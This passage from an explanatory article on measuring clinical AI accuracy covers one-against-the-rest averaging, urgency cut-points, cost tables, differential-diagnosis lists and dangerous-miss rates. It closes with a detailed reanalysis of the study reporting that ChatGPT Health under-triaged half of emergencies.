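| Model's label | Has heart attack | Has pneumonia | Has reflux | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heart attack** | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| **Pneumonia** | 1 | 24 | 6 | 31 |
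| **Reflux** | 4 | 6 | 51 | 61 |
| **Total** | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

One-against-the-rest counting takes each disease in turn as the target condition and treats the other two as its absence:

| Target condition | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 5 | 5 | 3 | 87 | 50% | 92% |
| Pneumonia | 24 | 6 | 7 | 63 | 80% | 87% |
| Reflux | 51 | 9 | 10 | 30 | 85% | 81% |

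A macro average gives each disease the same weight, so the macro-averaged sensitivity is (50 + 80 + 85) / 3, or 71.7%. A micro average adds up the counts first. The 80 true positives and 20 false negatives give 80%, the share of patients with the right diagnosis. Reflux dominates the micro average because most of the patients have it. The macro average reflects the missed heart attacks better, but it is less stable when a disease is rare.

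Averaging the accuracies gives a flattering result. Their mean is 86.7%, although 20% of the diagnoses are wrong, and the model's accuracy is highest for heart attacks, half of which it misses. Each wrong answer adds one false negative and one false positive, but also a true negative for every other disease. With k possible diseases,

average one-against-the-rest accuracy = 1 − 2 × (share of wrong answers) / k

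With eight diseases, a program that was wrong about every patient would still score 75%.

The heart scan study *Etiologic classification of suspected MINOCA using cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports* used eight categories. ChatGPT chose the right one for 105 of 156 patients (67.3%), but its average one-against-the-rest accuracy was 91.9%. Guessing at random would score about 78%. The measure also hides differences between readers. The most experienced doctor was right about 80.1% of the patients, 13 points more than ChatGPT, but the averages differ by only 3 points. The researchers made exact agreement their main measure and explain that true negatives in the rarer categories raise the averages. (One printed average must be an error. A second doctor had 68.6% exact agreement, which implies an average of about 92%, not the 82.0% in the study.)

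ChatGPT's results for one category show how much true negatives can hide a failure. All 105 of its correct answers were in other categories, so it recognized none of the 26 patients whose scans showed damage from a blocked or torn coronary artery. Its accuracy for this category was still about 83%, because it correctly kept 129 of the other 130 patients out of it. ChatGPT also had about 27 false positives for ordinary heart attacks, so it probably put most of the 26 there. The two categories look alike on a scan, and confusing them may matter less than calling the scan normal. Only the full eight-by-eight table would show how ChatGPT classified these patients.

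### Cutting an ordered scale

Unlike diseases, levels of urgency have an order, so researchers can divide the scale between any two adjacent levels and count everything above the cut as positive. A scale with four levels allows three such cuts.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 synthetic fever cases based on statistics from Nigerian primary care clinics. By the reference standard, 100 patients needed immediate referral to a hospital, 60 needed referral the same day and 40 could be treated at the clinic. Both authors work for Iyawo Health, which runs a clinical AI platform in 50 such clinics and reports a "100% safety record" for the platform without defining the term.

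The published percentages are enough to work out how many patients each model referred:

| Model | Emergencies labeled "refer now" | Emergencies labeled "refer now" or "refer today" | Patients needing any referral who got one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 156 of 160 (97.5%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 139 of 160 (86.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 131 of 160 (81.9%) |

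The smallest model has a sensitivity of 23%, 82% or 100%, depending on where the urgency scale is divided into positive and negative. It reaches 100% when only "refer now" cases count as ill but "refer today" also counts as a positive label. This measure accepts a delay of a few hours in an emergency. The emergencies included meningitis and sepsis, and Gabriel and Olawuyi warn that such a delay could well be fatal. They used this lenient measure in an earlier version of the benchmark and now recommend reporting the strict one too.

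The strict cut also reveals more false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 51 of the 60 same-day patients to go to hospital now, along with an unknown number of the 40 who could have stayed at the clinic. Its specificity for "needs referral now" was therefore at most 49%.

### A cost for each kind of mix-up

No single cut captures everything that can go wrong, since it treats all the levels on one side as the same. A cost table avoids this by assigning a cost to each combination of the correct level and the model's label. Gabriel and Olawuyi propose these costs for a typical Nigerian clinic:

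| Patient needs | Label: treat here | Label: refer today | Label: refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Referral today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Referral now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The expected cost is the same calculation as for two labels, with more terms. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 51 same-day patients whom it referred too urgently cost 51 × 2 = 102, and the 4 whom it kept at the clinic cost 4 × 5 = 20. It also referred 19 patients who needed no referral. The paper does not break these down by urgency, so they cost between 19 and 57. The total is 141 to 179, or 0.71 to 0.90 per patient. The same calculation for the other models, and for a program that always answers "refer now", gives:

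| | Cost from emergencies | Cost from same-day patients | Cost from patients who could stay | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 122 | 19 to 57 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 173 | 9 to 27 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Always "refer now" | 0 | 120 | 120 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 616 | 145 | 2 to 6 | about 3.8 |

The paper instead reports 1.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.86 for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures do not follow from its cost table, and they reverse the order of the two models.

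Some of the paper's verdicts also contradict its definitions. It classifies Claude Sonnet 4.6 as having "Conservative Escalation Bias", which requires a specificity of 30% or less for patients who could stay at the clinic, but the model's was 52.5%. It assigns three failures to Llama 3.3 70B, including a tendency to downgrade emergencies, although that model downgraded none. By the printed definitions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no failure mode, so the claim that every model has at least one is wrong. Llama 3.3 70B has one (unstable answers for same-day patients), and Llama 3.1 8B has one (downgrading emergencies).

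The ranking also depends on the mix of patients. Gabriel and Olawuyi deliberately made half of these cases emergencies to test safety. Suppose that only 2% of a clinic's patients need referral now and 18% need it today, and that each model's error rates at each level stay the same. The average cost is then 0.60 to 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.70 to 1.06 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.75 to 1.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3.1 8B now has the lowest average cost, even though it downgrades 77% of emergencies. Anyone who finds this unacceptable probably thinks that delaying an emergency is more than eight times as bad as a needless same-day referral, and can raise that number in the table. Gabriel and Olawuyi describe their costs as illustrative and say that each health system would have to set its own.

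### Lists of possible diagnoses

When a model may name any disease, the number of true negatives isn't meaningful. Suppose a patient has pneumonia and the model lists five diseases, including pneumonia. The list contains one true positive and four false positives. Every other disease is a true negative, so the number of true negatives depends on how many diseases the catalog contains. With 1,000 diseases, the specificity is 995 / 999, or 99.6%. A list of five wrong diseases would have a specificity of 99.5%.

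For this reason, studies of lists usually count only the other three cells. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) tests a diagnostic system on 570 short written cases. It counts each reference diagnosis as a true positive if the system lists it and as a false negative if not, and it counts any other diagnosis on the list as a false positive. These counts are enough to calculate sensitivity, positive predictive value and F1.

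Many studies report only "top-five accuracy", the share of patients whose correct diagnosis is among the first five on the list. This is a form of sensitivity, and the other four diagnoses don't affect it. A program can therefore be right for some patients by listing the same five common diagnoses for everyone. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records of patients with chest pain. The five most common main diagnoses covered 23% of these patients, so listing those five every time would give a top-five accuracy of 23%.

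Scoring a model on its top three or five diagnoses instead of its first can also change how it compares with doctors. In one study that Shujaat and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT-4's list of three included the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, and its first choice was right in 62%. The corresponding figures for specialists were 87% and 82%. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* reports a top-ten accuracy of 59.1% for a medical model and 33.6% for unassisted clinicians on 302 difficult published cases. If the patient has one disease, a full list of ten contains at least nine wrong diagnoses.

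A longer list can only raise sensitivity, but each added position usually helps fewer patients than the one before. These are invented results for 100 patients with one disease each:

| Length of list | True positives | False positives | Extra false positives per extra true positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 3 | 70 | 230 | 9 |
| 5 | 78 | 422 | 24 |
| 10 | 85 | 915 | 70 |

Listing ten diagnoses instead of five is worthwhile only if missing a disease is worse than adding 70 unnecessary entries. An unnecessary entry may take a moment of a doctor's thought or lead to a scan, so its harm depends on what the reader does with the list.

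*EarlyDx* (2026) shows this trade-off in emergency department records. Claude Opus 4.8 named 83% of the final diagnoses that the admission record supported, the highest share of any model, but only 17% of its diagnoses were correct, or about five false positives for every true positive. An experienced clinician using the same records listed 2.6 diagnoses per visit and found 68% of the supported ones, and 20% of the diagnoses listed were correct. A model trained further for this task listed about 1.2 per visit and had the highest positive predictive value and F1.

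The reference standard in *EarlyDx* was the hospital's billing codes, which omitted diseases that doctors suspected and then ruled out, so we can't conclude that the clinician was wrong 80% of the time. If a patient has chest pain and a fast pulse, a blood clot in the lungs belongs on the list even if a scan later shows none. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends judging a list by what was known when the model made it, not by the diagnosis that doctors confirmed later. This is fairer, but it replaces a fact about the patient with experts' opinions of which diseases were worth considering.

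### What can replace specificity

The simplest replacement is the positive predictive value, together with the average number of wrong diagnoses per patient. *Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers* (2025) calculates both sensitivity and positive predictive value separately for each disease:

top-k sensitivity for disease d = patients with d whose list includes d / all patients with d

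top-k positive predictive value for disease d = patients with d whose list includes d / all patients whose list includes d

The second formula detects when a program adds the same rare disease to every list, but its result depends on how common the disease is among the test cases.

Researchers can still measure specificity if they choose one disease and include patients who do not have it. Shujaat and colleagues describe a study of 128 photographs, all showing a mouth condition called oral lichen planus. Explaining the typical features to ChatGPT-4o raised its recognition rate from 59% to 77%, but because the study included no photographs of anything else, it could not show whether the model had become better at recognizing the condition or was only naming it more often.

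Some wrong diagnoses are closer to the truth than others. In another study in that review, ChatGPT's diagnosis matched the pathologists' in 59.8% of cases and was clinically similar in a further 9.8%, so its accuracy was about 60% or 70%, depending on whether near misses count. *H-DDx* (2025) gives partial credit according to how close two diseases are in the standard international classification. Its comparison of 22 models suggests that all-or-nothing scoring undervalues models specialized in medicine. But diseases with similar names can need very different treatments. Wu and colleagues point out that bleeding within the wall of the aorta near the heart needs surgery, while a tear farther along the same artery is usually treated with drugs. When the aim is to measure safety, partial credit should depend on whether the diagnosis would lead to the right care.

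### Diseases that a model must not miss

An average over all diagnoses can hide the few misses that kill patients. Wu and colleagues therefore report a "dangerous-miss rate" for five urgent causes of chest pain: heart attack, a blood clot in the lungs, a tear in the wall of the aorta, a collapsed lung, and fluid pressing on the heart. Their benchmark contains 9,302 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department, all of which led to admission. A model receives the patient's history and vital signs, orders tests one at a time, each at a stated price, and then submits a main diagnosis and any secondary ones. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compares these with the hospital's discharge diagnosis and gives a score from 1 to 5. A dangerous miss is a score of 1 or 2 for a patient whose main diagnosis was one of the five.

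The researchers tested ten open-weight models on 400 visits, of which 139 had such a diagnosis: 88 heart attacks, 40 clots, 7 aortic tears and 4 collapsed lungs. These are the results without images of the heart tracings (the counts follow from the percentages):

| Model | Average score | Dangerous misses (of 139) | Dangerous-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | 34 | 24.5% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 3.08 | 36 | 25.9% |
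| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 42 | 30.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 3.03 | 48 | 34.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | 49 | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | 50 | 36.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | 52 | 37.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | 55 | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | 56 | 40.3% |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.73 | 63 | 45.3% |

The model with the best average score had the third-lowest rate of dangerous misses. But with 139 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest rate runs from 18% to 32%, so the order of the three lowest rates could be due to chance.

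Many of the misses came from tests that the models did not order or did not repeat. The models correctly diagnosed a clot in the lungs in 84% of runs in which they ordered a CT scan of the chest arteries, but in only 44% of runs in which they did not. In one case, Qwen3.8-27B attributed a troponin level 39 times the upper limit to the patient's kidney disease. It wrote that a rising level would settle the question but never repeated the test, and it diagnosed chest pain unrelated to the heart when the patient was having a heart attack. The same model got the diagnosis right when it was given the whole record at once.

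Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou did the same task. After the researchers removed hurried or empty submissions, 307 visits remained, 125 of them with a time-critical diagnosis. The physicians missed 33.6% of these, with individual rates ranging from 25.6% to 50.0%. Qwen3.8-27B, given the heart tracings, missed 24.8% on the same visits. This is weak evidence that the model is safer than doctors, because the physicians worked with machine-translated records in an unfamiliar program and each saw different patients.

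The dangerous-miss rate depended little on the grader. When a physician and two versions of the judge scored the same 400 answers, the rate ranged only from 27.3% to 29.5%, while accuracy ranged from 46.0% to 58.5%. The graders mostly disagreed about partly correct answers, not about clear misses.

But the rate of dangerous misses does not count false positives. Naming the disease as a secondary diagnosis earns a score of 3, which is not a dangerous miss, so a program that added all five diseases to every list should have a rate of zero. Wu and colleagues name overdiagnosis as one of the leading causes of persistent errors, but they do not report how often the models wrongly diagnosed one of the five diseases in the other 261 patients.

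### Who decides what goes on the list

Wu and colleagues based their list on a chest pain guideline. They give three reasons for including a disease: it kills quickly without treatment, the treatment depends on speed, and a test in the emergency department can confirm it. They left out unstable angina, in which a narrowed heart artery causes pain but no lasting damage, because the immediate risk is lower and no test confirms it. The models named it as the main diagnosis in only a third of the runs on patients who had it, so including it would probably have raised the miss rates. They left out a tear in the esophagus because only four of the 9,302 patients had one. Four patients are too few to calculate a separate miss rate, but the disease is still dangerous to miss.

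*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) has no fixed list of dangerous diagnoses. The judge reads the reference account of each case and identifies the dangerous alternatives that it discusses or implies. A model loses credit for leaving one out, even if the patient did not have it. This error is a failure to consider a disease, not a false negative, and which omissions count depends on what the writer of the account thought worth mentioning.

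Rating the harm of each wrong diagnosis avoids the need for a list. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' diagnoses with those that ward doctors had recorded for 300 patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists provided the reference diagnoses. Three judge models then rated, from 1 to 5, how safe each patient would be if treatment followed the model's or ward doctor's diagnosis instead of the panel's. The models scored below 2, which the researchers treat as a severe risk, in 10% to 18% of cases. The ward doctors scored below 2 in 20% of a broadly random group of cases and in 23% of a group selected because the models disagreed with the ward.

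These shares depend on how strict the judges are, and the judges scored about one point lower than the specialists on average. After the researchers adjusted the judges' scores to match the specialists' and set the cutoff at 2.5, the share was under 3% for every model and for the ward. It is also unclear what the shares measure, because the text describes them as safety scores but the table's caption describes a composite that includes diagnostic quality.

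Some of the models' apparent errors may have been mistakes by the panels. Senior specialists reviewed 20 cases on which the models and the panel had disagreed most. Measured against the specialists' new diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels. However, the specialists had seen the models' answers, which may have influenced them.

A harm rating can capture a dangerous miss even when nobody thought to list the disease in advance, but it combines misses with false alarms. A model could score poorly because it overlooked a stroke or because it diagnosed a cancer the patient did not have. Researchers can separate the two errors by counting both for each disease on a fixed list. Clinicians who treat such patients should help choose the diseases before anyone sees the results, because leaving out one that a model often misses can make the model look safer.

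## A worked case: the report that ChatGPT Health missed half of emergencies

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI had introduced in January. The product recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, and headlines such as Pulse Today's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* spread the result. The 52% was calculated correctly, but all the emergencies were versions of two illnesses. The figure also depends on how the researchers asked for an answer and which answers they counted as misses.

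### 960 answers about 30 scenarios

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied four details of these 60 vignettes: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. The 16 combinations produced 960 prompts, each of which started a new conversation.

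Every prompt ended with the same instructions to write a short explanation, choose one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now) and state a confidence level. ChatGPT Health had to rely only on the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

Three physicians, all of them authors of the study, independently assigned the correct levels. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90), but one of them had collected the guidelines that all three used, so they could have made the same mistakes. Half of the scenarios had one correct level. For the other half, the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels. These are the results (the counts follow from the percentages):

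| Correct level | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 45 (35.2%) | – | 83 (64.8%) |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 119 (93.0%) | 8 (6.2%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 123 (76.9%) | 2 (1.2%) | 35 (21.9%) |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 31 (48.4%) | 33 (51.6%) | – |
| Home or weeks | 1 | 32 | 32 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
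| Weeks or 24–48 hours | 2 | 64 | 48 (75.0%) | 1 (1.6%) | 15 (23.4%) |
| 24–48 hours or emergency | 12 | 384 | 382 (99.5%) | 2 (0.5%) | 0 |

The last row includes suspected appendicitis, bleeding in the gut and a blood clot in the leg. An answer about these patients counted as under-triage only if it recommended waiting for weeks or staying at home. Because the physicians accepted two levels for these patients, anything short of the emergency department was an error in only two scenarios. The supplement's tables do not show how many of the 384 answers recommended emergency care.

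ChatGPT Health gave 35 answers that were too urgent for patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The only level above that is the emergency department, so all 35 answers sent patients there unnecessarily. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room, which is wrong for these 35 answers but may be true of the patients who could stay at home. For the target condition "needs emergency care now", the scenarios with one correct level give 31 true positives, 33 false negatives and at least 35 false positives. If none of the false positives were patients who could stay at home, the specificity was between 91% and 92%.

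The 64.8% over-triage of patients who could stay at home also comes from four complaints: a sore throat, palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 answers about the rectal bleeding. That is an error by the study's labels, but a needless appointment does much less harm than a missed emergency. Without measurements, 61 of 64 answers about the four complaints were too urgent, compared with 22 of 64 with them.

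### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The two emergencies were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four more, all with unmistakable symptoms. The supplement gives the misses for each:

| Emergency | With measurements | Symptoms and history only | Total missed |
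|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, peak airflow is about 60% of the patient's best and blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret these as signs of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health's explanations often mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences, then recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

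The 64 answers cover only two illnesses, so adding a third could have changed the result considerably. If the study had included another emergency with 32 answers and ChatGPT Health had recognized it every time, the miss rate would have been 33 of 96, or 34%. If ChatGPT Health had missed it every time, the rate would have been 68%.

Several other rates follow from the same data:

| Answers counted | Under-triaged | Rate | What the rate measures |
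|---|---|---|---|
| The two original emergencies | 33 of 64 | 51.6% | Misses for an asthma attack and ketoacidosis |
| All six emergencies | 33 of 192 | 17.2% | The average miss rate over six illnesses, weighted equally |
| One correct level, "24–48 hours" or "emergency" | 35 of 224 | 15.6% | How often a patient with an urgent problem was told to wait too long |
| All scenarios with one correct level | 43 of 480 | 9.0% | The share of these answers that were not urgent enough |

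ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, but Pulse Today wrongly reported that it under-triaged more than half of all the cases it received. Among all answers to cases with one correct triage level, 9.0% were under-triage.

Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers that they added the four textbook emergencies to find the limits of the failure. They take the results as a sign that the product recognizes emergencies with classic symptoms but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to develop. A pooled rate would hide that difference. It would also combine tests run more than two weeks apart. The researchers tested the textbook emergencies on January 27, after the main tests, and acknowledge that OpenAI might have changed the model in between.

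Both are good reasons not to replace 52% with 17%. But the researchers' interpretation rests on two illnesses, and ChatGPT Health recognized one of them, ketoacidosis, in 27 of 32 answers. The evidence for a general weakness with developing emergencies therefore comes mostly from one asthma attack. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies among its users. That estimate would require knowing which emergencies they ask about and how often.

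### If "within 24 to 48 hours" counts as a catch

ChatGPT Health gave all 33 missed emergencies the letter C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". If both C and D counted as positive, its sensitivity for the two original emergencies would rise from 48.4% to 100%. Its sensitivity for the broader target condition "needs a doctor within 48 hours" would be 99.1% (222 of 224).

This more lenient measure is hard to defend for these patients, because someone whose breathing is failing may not survive a two-day wait. However, ChatGPT Health did not recommend staying at home or booking a routine appointment in any of the 33 answers, although Pulse Today reported that it suggested these in some situations that required a hospital.

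The scale also lacks a level for same-day care. A doctor might tell someone with a worsening asthma attack to go to an urgent care clinic within a few hours. That advice falls between C and D, so whoever labels it has to choose one. The gap made little difference to Ramaswamy and colleagues' scoring, because ChatGPT Health output the letter itself, but it matters a great deal when the product answers in prose.

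### Objections from reviewers and OpenAI

The reviewers raised many of these problems before publication. One pointed out that the prompts did not resemble what patients write, and suggested letting the product answer freely and then converting its answers into urgency levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had used a single prompt template without trying alternatives. They kept the forced choice because it made the scoring reproducible, and added the issue to the paper's limitations.

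The same reviewer later noted that asthma accounted for most of the misses and that the product did better across all the emergencies combined. The reviewer also objected that variants which barely affect the answers are not 960 separate tests. The researchers agreed and added a sentence saying that nobody had tested whether the failure extends to other acute illnesses. At another reviewer's request, they dropped the title "Under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence", which suggested a finding about many products.

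The 16 variants are more useful for their intended purpose, which was to test whether irrelevant details change the advice. In the scenarios with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted in 32 of 240 answers when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and in 8 of 240 otherwise. The study found no significant effect of race or gender, but it had too few misses to rule out an effect.

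Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that real users would probably fare no better, because the vignettes were complete and well organized. Their results give little support for this in emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed 18 of 32 emergencies with measurements and 15 of 32 without them, so leaving them out did not increase the misses. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and real messages differ in other ways, such as describing symptoms vaguely, so actual use could be safer or more dangerous than the test.

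OpenAI objected that the test did not resemble normal use. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the company also pointed out that users and the chatbot often ask follow-up questions that can change the assessment. This criticism is fair, because the test prompt discouraged questions. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have asked the asthma patient the right questions, or that the answers would have led it to recommend emergency care. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing results from real conversations.

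### The same vignettes in four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, whose comparisons of forced letters and free text came up earlier, ran the original 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the reference variant, in which nobody plays down the symptoms and nothing obstructs care. Each vignette appeared in four formats:

- the original prompt, with its forced letter
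- the original wording without the answer instructions, so that the model replied in free text
- the same facts rewritten as a patient might put them, with a reply in free text
- the patient's wording followed by a request for one letter and nothing else

A physician who had not seen the models' answers checked the rewritten messages, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two judge models then assigned a level to each free-text answer. The table shows how many answers recommended the emergency department, with both judges' counts where they differ:

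| Emergency | Original prompt | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
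| **Under-triage** | **16.7%** | **35.4%** | **50.0%** | **20.8%** |

The 16.7% covers other models and only the two original illnesses, so it is unrelated to the 17.2% from pooling ChatGPT Health's six emergencies. The 50.0% also doesn't confirm the original 52%, because it comes from different models answering in a different format.

The fairest comparison with ChatGPT Health uses the same reference variants, on which it missed one of four emergencies. It gave only one answer per vignette, which is too few to tell whether the other models did better. The reference variant can also give an unusual result. On the asthma attack without measurements, ChatGPT Health was correct in only one of 16 attempts, and that attempt was the reference variant.

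The original prompt's 16.7% might also have been higher with all 16 variants. In a smaller check on the two emergencies without measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 13 of the 16 variants without a reassuring friend or relative, but in only 3 of the 16 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 32. Three of the newer models that Yamin and colleagues tested on all the variants also recognized nearly every emergency when they had to answer yes or no. The original result therefore does not apply to language models in general.

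### Same-day advice one level down

Every free-text answer about an emergency that judges rated below D was labeled C, "within 24 to 48 hours". Most of these answers recommended getting care sooner. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing someone the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or no test was available. For asthma, they recommended care within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. The judges had instructions to label the main recommendation and ignore conditional warnings, so they labeled advice to get care "today" as C.

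The same letter therefore stood for different advice in the two studies. ChatGPT Health chose an option that explicitly allowed a wait of 24 to 48 hours, whereas the free-text answers mostly said to get care that day. Counting both as missed emergencies follows the scale but makes the free-text answers look more dangerous than they were.

The two judges disagreed about this distinction. Of the six answers about ketoacidosis in the original wording, one judge counted five as misses and the other counted one. AcuityBench, which used a much larger set of cases, found a similar shift toward lower urgency when models answered in conversation.

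A physician labeled a sample of 23 answers to check the judges, including two about the emergencies without measurements. The physician agreed that both answers recommended level C, and considered that advice appropriate and safe. In total, the physician rated 20 of the 23 answers as safe, and also disagreed with the original label for the asthma attack, a case that accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses. If C were acceptable for that patient, ChatGPT Health would have missed 5 of the 32 remaining emergencies, or 15.6%.

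One physician's opinion shows that the 52% depends on a judgment, which emergency physicians from outside both teams could check. That opinion does not overturn a label on which three others agreed, especially as the sample was small and deliberately difficult. The case for emergency care is stronger in the vignette with raised carbon dioxide than in the one that gives only symptoms, yet both had the same label.

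### How far the replication goes

The first version of the replication made a bolder claim in its title, which attributed the failures to the evaluation format and "not model capability." It contained only a smaller study, in which five models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam-style format and 70.1% with patient-style messages. But the 17 scenarios were new, and their case of ketoacidosis was much more obvious than the original study's, with vomiting, rapid breathing and three days without insulin.

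On the original vignettes, by contrast, the six models were right less often with patient-style messages and free text (78.7%) than with the original prompt (81.8%). Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed the title to "not only model capability" and withdrew the general claim that natural conversation restores triage accuracy. They now conclude that the format can create or remove apparent failures.

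Their design cannot distinguish worse advice from stricter scoring. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so a model that chose D when asked for a letter may have given less urgent advice in prose. To isolate the effect of scoring, the team would have to apply different labeling rules to the same answers. The two letter formats also differ, because the original prompt asks for an explanation and the new one forbids it.

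The replication also did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. According to the original study's log, the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, which was not among the six models. A company can add its own instructions and safeguards to a model, so testing the same model through a programming interface might give different results. All four formats also stopped after the model's first reply, so no patient could answer its questions or supply missing information. In the free-text formats, 60% of the patient-style messages received an answer that made more urgent care conditional on missing information, and 37% received at least one question.

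### Inside three smaller models

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for where the format changes the answer. They used three small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). A simple classifier used the numbers each model computed from a vignette to predict whether emergency care was an acceptable answer.

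The classifier did this almost perfectly while the models read the patient's description, with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. Just before the models produced an answer letter, the AUC was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53, close to guessing, for Qwen. The models' internal patterns at that point mostly reflected the list of answer options, not the medical content. The researchers conclude that the format probably has its effect when the model chooses an answer, not when it reads the case.

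The evidence is suggestive at best. These models process text from left to right and the answer options came after the patient's story, so the format could not have affected how the models processed it. The AUC also fell by about as much just before a free-text answer, so the loss of information about urgency can't by itself explain why the formats gave different results. When the researchers altered some of the internal patterns linked to the format, at most 2 of the smaller Gemma's 60 answers changed.

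The smaller Gemma was right about 55.0% of the vignettes when it answered with a letter and 71.7% when it answered in free text. Shuffling which letter stood for which urgency level raised its accuracy with letters to 69.8%, so most of the gap came from the original arrangement of the options. The larger Gemma did better with a letter (81.7% against 71.7%). A correction calculated for one model would therefore be wrong for another, and nobody knows whether forcing ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter raised or lowered its accuracy.

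### What stands

ChatGPT Health did give the answers that Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded. In January 2026 it repeatedly rated seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours as enough for a patient with a worsening asthma attack, and it sometimes did the same for ketoacidosis. The ketoacidosis misses are fewer but harder to excuse, because the explanations often included the correct diagnosis, which the guidelines classify as an emergency. In the later test, the product recognized every stroke, severe allergic reaction, case of meningitis and torn aorta.

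Another finding does not depend on the choice between C and D. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line number when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. The researchers tested seven such scenarios in 224 conversations, and the banner appeared in only 41. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 conversations without measurements and in none of the 16 with them. The banner should not disappear because a user adds normal blood results. Every patient in this part of the test had suicidal thoughts, so the study can't show how often the banner appears unnecessarily.

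The finding that ChatGPT Health missed half of emergencies can't be taken as a general rate, because it depends on the two illnesses chosen, the label for the asthma attack and the decision to count C as a miss. The replication shows that the answer format can also change the miss rate considerably in other models, but it doesn't show how much the format changed the rate for ChatGPT Health.

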